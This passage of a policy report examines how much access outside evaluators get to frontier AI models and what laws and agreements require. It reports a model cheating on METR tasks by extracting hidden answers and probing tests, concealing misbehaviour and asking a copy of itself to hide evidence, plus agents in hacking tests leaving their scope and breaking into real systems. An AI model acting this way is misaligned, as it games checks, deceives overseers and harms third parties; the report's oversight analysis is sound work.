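If U grows exponentially, this ratio stays the same over time. If it grows faster than that, the same delay costs outsiders more each year. The post illustrates this with figures for software research from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project:

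| Date in the forecast | Speed-up from the newest model | Speed-up from a model three months older | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | About 2× | 1.4× |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 9× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 20× |

The argument depends on that forecast. According to the post, the gap should be smaller for outsiders, because AI will probably speed up much of their work less than it speeds up software research.

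A commenter who agreed with the post pointed out that studying a model requires different access from using it, and considered both about equally important. Researchers who study models need fine-tuning, prefill and access to internals. Without any of these, a safety group could use the newest model to write its code faster but couldn't test whether that model has a hidden goal.

The post's author thought safeguards weren't yet a serious obstacle, but several commenters disagreed. One, who works on ways to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, said cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for that work, even on Opus 4.8. Another said Fable had blocked work on pretraining, even with toy models. But a third commenter, who took care to use neutral language, had used about two million tokens on interpretability work with small models without triggering a block. These are anecdotes,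 and the difference may be due to wording or to earlier text in the conversation.

Commenters also disagreed about whether groups with special access should disclose it. Some worried that disclosure would attract hackers and lead other groups to request the same access, which might make labs less willing to grant it. Others replied that labs can easily refuse requests, and that evaluators should be able to say publicly when they lack access they need. Secrecy also makes it harder for new applicants to know what a lab might agree to.

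One commenter doubted that labs would keep their best models to themselves, because labs need the revenue. The author then estimated a perhaps 10% chance that the current generation would be the last one widely available. Another commenter argued that as labs come to rely less on trusting every employee, they will need fine-tuning services that are safe even if an attacker uses them, and that opening those services to outsiders would then take little extra effort.

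Even a willing lab may not be free to grant access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a US directive of 12 June 2026 that barred non-US nationals from using Mythos and Fable. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. On 26 June, the company said the government would let it release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide as of 1 July.

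## What contracted and embedded evaluators can see

A few organisations have signed agreements with the labs that give them much deeper access than any customer or grant recipient has. Contracted evaluators test a model from outside, often shortly before its release. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months and can see some of its records and talk to some of its staff. The lab chooses both kinds of evaluator and usually keeps some say over what they publish.

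### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without safeguards (called "railfree"), and the raw reasoning traces, all through an API. It also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about its main safety claims. METR could therefore make several comparisons that ordinary customers can't, but it couldn't get a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

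METR wanted to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs. If t is that time for a given task and h is the model's time horizon, METR's method fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The probability is 50% when t equals h, and β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. To estimate h well, METR needs reliable results from tasks long enough for the model to fail often.

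Sol cheated on these software tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check.

METR's standard method counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

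Raw traces can help an evaluator recognise cheating, but if the model copied the answer, they don't show whether it could have found the answer honestly. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes or reword the tasks and run them again, so it needed better tasks more than deeper access.

METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Relying on OpenAI's scores makes the conclusion less independent than a successful measurement would have been.

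METR also saw Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI told it about internal incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found this somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported the misconduct. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. Apollo Research couldn't interpret GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misconduct for this reason. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to resolve this problem, and that testing a model just before release isn't enough.

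### Who approves the text

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of the Sol evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check for confidential information and leave its safety conclusions alone. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

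OpenAI's standard contract terms required evaluators to get written approval before publishing, according to sample clauses in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators also had to keep the outputs of non-public models confidential unless OpenAI permitted otherwise. A model counted as non-public if OpenAI hadn't released it by the planned publication date. If bad test results led OpenAI to hold a model back, those results would stay confidential, even though the public might have the most reason to want them.

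The same clauses make the contract's terms confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results. METR accepts that a company should be able to check for accidental leaks of its technology. But an approval right can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator may leave out whatever it expects the company to reject.

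METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report, published in May, covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. No company had the right to approve the public report.

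METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. An outsider with only an API couldn't study this, since the answer depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. METR examined whether agents were able to start one, whether they might try, and whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

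The companies still had considerable influence:

- METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose.
- Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details disappeared without a note.
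- Each company saw a draft a week before publication. METR made small corrections and additions in response, but didn't ask for approval.
- Until it had approved any of its own non-public information for the report, a company could leave without METR telling anyone.

The last term creates a selection problem, because a company with bad results has more reason to leave than one with good results. If five companies had joined and the one with the weakest monitoring had left after reading its private report, the public report would cover only the other four, and readers would have no way of knowing about the fifth. An assessment on these terms could therefore make the industry look safer than it is.

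METR also says that needing good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account is direct evidence that a company still has influence after losing the approval right, because the evaluator needs the company's permission to return.

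### When tests without safeguards go wrong

Labs have a practical reason to limit outside tests, as two incidents in July 2026 showed. OpenAI (2026) described both in a statement on 4 August.

In the first, UK AISI tested whether agents could break into a simulated network. It turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking classifiers and gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. UK AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models.

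In one of the two cases, Sol used a login token that another lab's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The setup didn't work, and UK AISI found no evidence that the code had reached anyone. UK AISI stopped the tests about an hour after detecting the activity, but by then they had been running for three days.

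The second incident involved Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target in one task had the same name as a real website. A model broke into that site and used login details it found there.

OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to third-party testing. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets requirements for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests. Evaluators could therefore face more conditions before they get a model version without safeguards.

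These incidents strengthen the case for caution because both testers were vetted partners acting in good faith, and checking a researcher's identity doesn't stop an agent from leaving the test environment. But better isolation would address that danger without withholding the model, and reading traces or old training records doesn't create it. OpenAI had the same problem in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

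### The case for working inside the lab

After the Hugging Face attack, Apollo Research argued that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons to look inside an AI company. A model can do serious harm while staff use it internally, before any release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it runs agents. And a finished model may recognise a test, which is also part of Apollo's argument for white-box access.

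The first two reasons are stronger for embedding in particular. A lab could give an evaluator activations through a remote service, but to learn whether staff act on a monitor's alarms, the evaluator has to see the alarms and what the staff did next.

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Altman made the promise on 12 September. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, published an open letter with conditions for making the offer work. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

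According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asks that evaluators have:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- freedom to publish their results
- unhampered access to the board and other governing bodies
- protection from retaliation

It also asks each lab to bring in several evaluators with different specialities. The coalition includes METR and AVERI, which could gain work and influence from such access. That is a reason to check their arguments, though most of the conditions would help any evaluator report a finding the lab disliked.

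Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluation could fail even with good access if evaluators have too few resources or the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to test specific safety claims that the developer makes, an approach modeled partly on independent auditing in other industries.

OpenAI set out its own terms for safety assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed four areas and seven principles, including time to fix problems before findings are published. Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, who could protect themselves better if they knew.

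By October, the main disagreement was over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this because they worried about trade secrets (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

Three days after that report, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers would get employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. That is the deepest access reported in any of the four cases, but "employee-level" is vague, since an engineer who trains models and a member of the sales team presumably see very different things. The term also doesn't specify which systems METR can open, how long it will have access, or whether Anthropic can remove material from its reports, all of which affect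 how useful the access is.

In November, METR published an assessment of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development. The assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator can therefore publish an uncomfortable finding about a company it depends on for access.

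### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies model behaviour. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them "embedded assessors". Their assignments differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Length | Who controls publication |
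|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, and monitoring systems | Four months, with a team of six | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | Unknown | Goodfire plans to publish findings; OpenAI's rights are unknown |
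| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Unknown | Unknown |
| Transluce | Selected alignment evaluations, a handful of models with raw traces, past transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions |

An evaluator can test a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to find out when a bad behaviour appeared, whereas testing the finished model shows only that it is there. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, this one of OpenAI's monitors.

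Goodfire's access comes closest to allowing the white-box experiments that outsiders otherwise have to run on open-weight models. But its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Declining the offer is some evidence of independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to assess a possible buyer.

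Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms for this kind of access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team. The team can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee.

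Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. If Transluce found that a released model deceived its users in 1% of tests and an internal one did so in 10%, the public would learn only the first figure. The board's committee will get the unredacted findings, so people with authority over the company would know the second figure, but no outside team could try to replicate it.

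### Redactions and conversations with staff

Apollo Research has negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports one of Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can say how this affected its conclusions and how far readers can still judge them.

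This is a clear improvement on the contract for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion altogether. Readers still can't check a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, so they have to trust Apollo, which warns them where they are doing so.

The rules on conversations are stricter. According to NPR, Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. That could discourage an employee from reporting a problem that their managers would rather keep quiet.

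Apollo also can't publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap. Without access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say that OpenAI refused and that this limited Apollo's conclusions, but it may not say what the engineer said.

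OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting confirmation, since an employee can be mistaken or know only some of the facts. Requiring a second source would address that. But the rule lets OpenAI choose whether to be that source, which makes it weakest where Apollo has the least access to records.

### Whether this is what Altman promised

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

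Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are valuable and the evaluators well chosen, but that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement on AI safety, and didn't mention the pledge.

The programme also meets only some of the conditions in the open letter. OpenAI has brought in four evaluators with different specialities, and Transluce can go directly to a board committee. But the evaluators are only partly free to publish, and they don't have the same access as OpenAI's own assessors.

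OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Starting small is reasonable for a company that has never let outsiders into these systems. Transluce and OpenAI have already agreed that a broader assessment should follow in early 2027.

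The dispute sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen said discussions were continuing and that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence them.

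OpenAI's announcement partly supports Chen, because it divided Apollo's work into two stages. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI promised access to selected models and checkpoints, along with evaluation results and monitoring systems. Access to one part of one model's training is much less than that. And if the wider access arrived after two months, half of Apollo's pilot would already be over.

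The scope determines what Apollo can conclude. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. The pilot is meant to test all four:

1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests don't bring it out.
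3. Models have never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Records from one part of one model's training could provide evidence on the first claim, but only for that part. They couldn't support the third claim, which covers everything the company's agents have done.

The third claim would be hard to prove even with good access. As with rare harmful answers, finding no subversion in 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts would rule out only rates above about 1 in 10,000. If OpenAI's agents had completed 10 million runs, there could still have been up to about 1,000 attempts. Apollo could improve on this by searching the runs that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, but only if OpenAI let it see them.

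Nightingale's researchers think the access on offer isn't enough to assess the four claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo may therefore not be able to determine whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against users or whether safeguards would notice. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo does have the right to explain its limits, so it can at least publish that it couldn't tell, instead of leaving readers to assume that it found nothing wrong.

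The table compares the four levels of access. An entry for contracted or embedded evaluators means that at least one such evaluator has had that access. "Unknown" means that no published terms settle the question.

| | Public API | Application programmes | Contracted evaluation | Embedded evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | Summaries at most | Same as the public API | Full traces for some evaluators | Full traces for Transluce |
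| Safeguards off | No, apart from some Google filters | Reduced for verified security and biology work | Yes, for some tests | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning | Some OpenAI models; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 | No extra access | Unknown | Unknown |
| Internals | No | No, apart from Anthropic's 2024 steering trial | Unknown | Yes for Goodfire; unknown for the others |
| Training checkpoints | No | No | Some early versions before release | Selected checkpoints for Apollo and METR |
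| Old models | Until retirement, with few exceptions | Same as the public API; Claude Opus 3 on request | Unknown | Unknown |
| Freedom to publish | Yes, within the company's terms | Mostly; Anthropic reviewed studies of its usage data | OpenAI's approval needed for GPT-5.6 Sol; no approval right over METR's four-company report | OpenAI can request redactions from Apollo and Transluce; Anthropic's terms with METR unknown |

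## What laws, codes and agreements require

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators and negotiated what each one could see. A law could instead require labs to give certain outsiders a raw trace, an off switch or a retired model. As of December 2026, none of the main European and American rules gives an independent academic a right to any of these, though the EU's Code of Practice comes closest.

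| Rule | Who gets access | Raw trace | Safeguards off | Reasoning off | Retired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, before release | Evaluators the lab appoints | Where appropriate | Where appropriate | Not listed | Not covered |
| EU Code of Practice, after release | Evaluators the lab selects | Yes | The version with the fewest safeguards | Not listed | No |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unclear |
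| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator the lab chooses | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California and New York laws | Nobody | No | No | No | No |
| US government testing agreements | Government testers | Unknown | Possible | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers a regulator has vetted | No | No | No | No |

### The EU Code of Practice

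The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice that details how companies can meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

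That chapter contains two promises about outside evaluators. The first, in Appendix 3.5, commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for the risk assessment before release. These evaluators should get "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities), reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, past test results, and enough computing power and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, though the Code's 20 days is an example and not a required minimum.

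The second promise, in Measure 3.5, applies once the model is on the market. Signatories will give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market
- that version's reasoning traces
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and its traces

Signatories also promise to publish the criteria they use to assess applications. An academic could therefore apply for the raw traces that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold from customers and grant recipients. But a lab could reply that its few existing evaluators are an adequate number, and the Code gives rejected applicants no way to appeal.

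Applicants must be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and freedom from its control in reaching conclusions. Most university teams would meet that test. Their project would also have to concern a systemic risk. The Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Deceiving overseers clearly falls under loss of control, but it's less clear that Yuan and colleagues' dilemma about a pay rise would.

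If a lab accepts a team to run that experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra, the team could read the traces and use a version with fewer safeguards when classifiers block some of the dilemmas. It would still lack a control condition without reasoning, because neither promise mentions one. For tests before release, the team could argue that access without this control is inadequate because the Code requires "internal validity", which a company can show, under the Code's glossary, by controlling for confounding variables and varying parts of the test. This is a reasonable reading, but the lab decides first what counts as adequate. The argument is weaker after release, when the Code lists what evaluators get and also leaves out activations, logits and fine-tuning.

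### Publication, exemptions and retirement

Evaluators who get access after release have better publication terms than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. A signatory can't delay or block their findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. It also promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. Technical retaliation would presumably include banning their accounts. The promise resembles the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024, but it protects only the evaluators a lab has selected.

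The Code doesn't repeat the 30-day limit for evaluators who work before release. They must agree to protect confidential information if they need access to it, and their contract sets the other terms. OpenAI's right to block publication of some of METR's conclusions would be hard to reconcile with the definition of independence, although a company could argue that it controlled only what METR published, not what it concluded.

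Both promises exempt a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially increase the risk. It must also raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known difference that would make it more dangerous. A small, cheap model will often qualify, but a new flagship usually won't. The word "known" weakens this test, because a model could score the same as its predecessor but deceive users more often, and the company would not have to give outsiders access unless it had reason to suspect this.

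A company can also go ahead with a release if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The access provisions don't cover retired models. The Code defines monitoring after release as ending when the company withdraws the model from the market, so the promise of access ends then. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was available for eight weeks. If an evaluator had reported a problem two weeks after its release and Google had used the full 30 business days, the finding would have come out just as the model was withdrawn. The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, but a company can show this in other ways, such as by securely giving the EU's AI Office its test data and code.

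### What the AI Act itself requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate their systemic-risk models, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. A recital, which explains the law without creating duties, mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. Only the Code contains the specific promises about traces and safeguards.

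These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, the Act is binding and the Code is still voluntary. A signatory that refused every outside applicant would break its promise under the Code but wouldn't automatically breach the Act. It would, however, find it harder to use the Code as evidence of compliance with the Act.

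Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. OpenAI will have shut down o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by then.

The Act contains one power to compel access. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, run its own evaluation of a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the company's documents aren't enough. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to cover activations or a run without reasoning. The Commission can fine a company that refuses.

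Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. An academic could therefore see a raw trace, but only on the Commission's behalf and on a question the Commission had chosen. Separately, a panel of independent scientific experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. A researcher who found a worrying pattern through the public API could take it to a member of the panel, but would have no right to the data from any investigation that followed.

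### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

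The outside evaluator assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. An auditor could answer it by confirming that a monitor raises an alarm when it should and that staff respond, without running an experiment on the model. The Accord does not specify what access the auditor must have, and it does not require a public report. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards this commitment, but a conventional audit of procedures might also satisfy it.

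Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a lab or what independence requires, so two labs could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells audits of this kind and would gain from stricter standards, but the omission is plain from the Accord's text. The EU Code at least defines independence.

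Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. However, the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

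### American laws and government testing

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that involved none can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

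SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a researcher who can read only summaries of a model's reasoning couldn't check a lab's statement that the reasoning showed no sign of sabotage. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the law gives researchers no means of gathering evidence for one.

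New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it creates a state office to oversee those developers. It doesn't give outside researchers access to models either.

Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation, Duball reports, so access at the federal level depends on agreements between the labs and the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before and after release. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that allowed developers to supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center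 for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

An executive order followed in June. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access before a release. But the order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the White House declined to publish the framework for reviewing models (Fortune, 2026). Academics therefore can't see what the government tests for or repeat its tests.

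The independence of the government's testers is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been told to report informally to a White House office.

One proposal would make the centre's pre-release test mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that under this plan the centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on the centre's capacity to test on time. Even if the centre met every deadline, the plan would give access to a government body but not to universities.

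### What the EU requires of online platforms

The EU already gives academics a legal route to data that companies would rather keep, but the companies are online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The procedure for data that isn't public opened in October 2025 and works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The application must show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and needs it to study a systemic risk in the EU. It must also disclose who funds the work and commit the researcher to publishing the results free of charge.
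2. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland, makes the final decision. If it approves the researcher, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so on only two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or access would create a significant security weakness or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative.
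4. The coordinator has another 15 days to accept or reject the change.
5. The platform provides the data, if necessary in a secure environment that the researcher can't copy it from.

Platforms that don't comply risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One was obstructing researchers' access to public data, which platforms must allow under a separate duty in the same article.

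The most useful part for AI research is that a regulator decides who qualifies. If the same rule applied to AI labs, a lab couldn't favour friendly evaluators or turn down a project because it expected an embarrassing result. The rule on objections would also work well for AI labs. Under the Code of Practice, a lab that doesn't want to release raw traces because competitors could train on them can choose another applicant. Under the objections rule, it would have to offer the researcher an alternative, such as running their program on the traces and returning the counts.

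Other parts of the procedure fit AI models badly. Article 40 covers data a platform already holds, such as records of which posts it recommended. A lab may hold stored traces, but the activations for a new prompt don't exist until someone runs the model, so the lab could truthfully object that it doesn't have them. A version of the procedure for models would have to require labs to run experiments, and set rules on how much computing a researcher can ask for and who pays. For retired models, it would also have to require labs to keep the weights and load them again on request.

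Vetting would also be harder. The main danger with platform data is a breach of users' privacy, and coordinators can judge whether a university's storage is secure. A model without safeguards can attack other people's computers even when the researcher testing it is honest, as happened to UK AISI and Irregular in July 2026. A regulator would have to inspect the test environment as well as the applicant, which takes expertise that a national media or telecoms authority may not have. The regulator could start with requests that don't carry this danger, such as setting the temperature or turning off reasoning with the usual classifiers still on.

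## Proposals for research-grade interfaces

A regulator that wanted labs to run experiments for outsiders would first have to specify what the labs must build. Researchers have drafted such specifications since 2023. Their designs generally keep the model on the lab's computers, but differ on how much of the model researchers can change and who decides which researchers get access.

### Four designs

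In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed a research API with five features beyond ordinary sampling: more information about the model, log probabilities with a choice of sampling methods, versions that stay available after the lab releases a successor, fine-tuning, and "model families". The models in a family differ in only one respect, such as size, so a researcher could test whether larger models trained on the same data deceive more. A lab could build the research API on its commercial service or run it separately. A separate service could have stricter security without slowing the service for paying customers.

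Bucknall and Trager propose that a board independent of the company's own research weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each project. Researchers would get the least access their project needed, and only the most trusted would get the most sensitive information, on condition that they didn't share it. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that this could limit what researchers publish. They left activations and weights out of their proposal because these are sensitive and because the methods for studying them were immature. The second reason is weaker now that Anthropic has used steering to study how awareness of a test affects its models.

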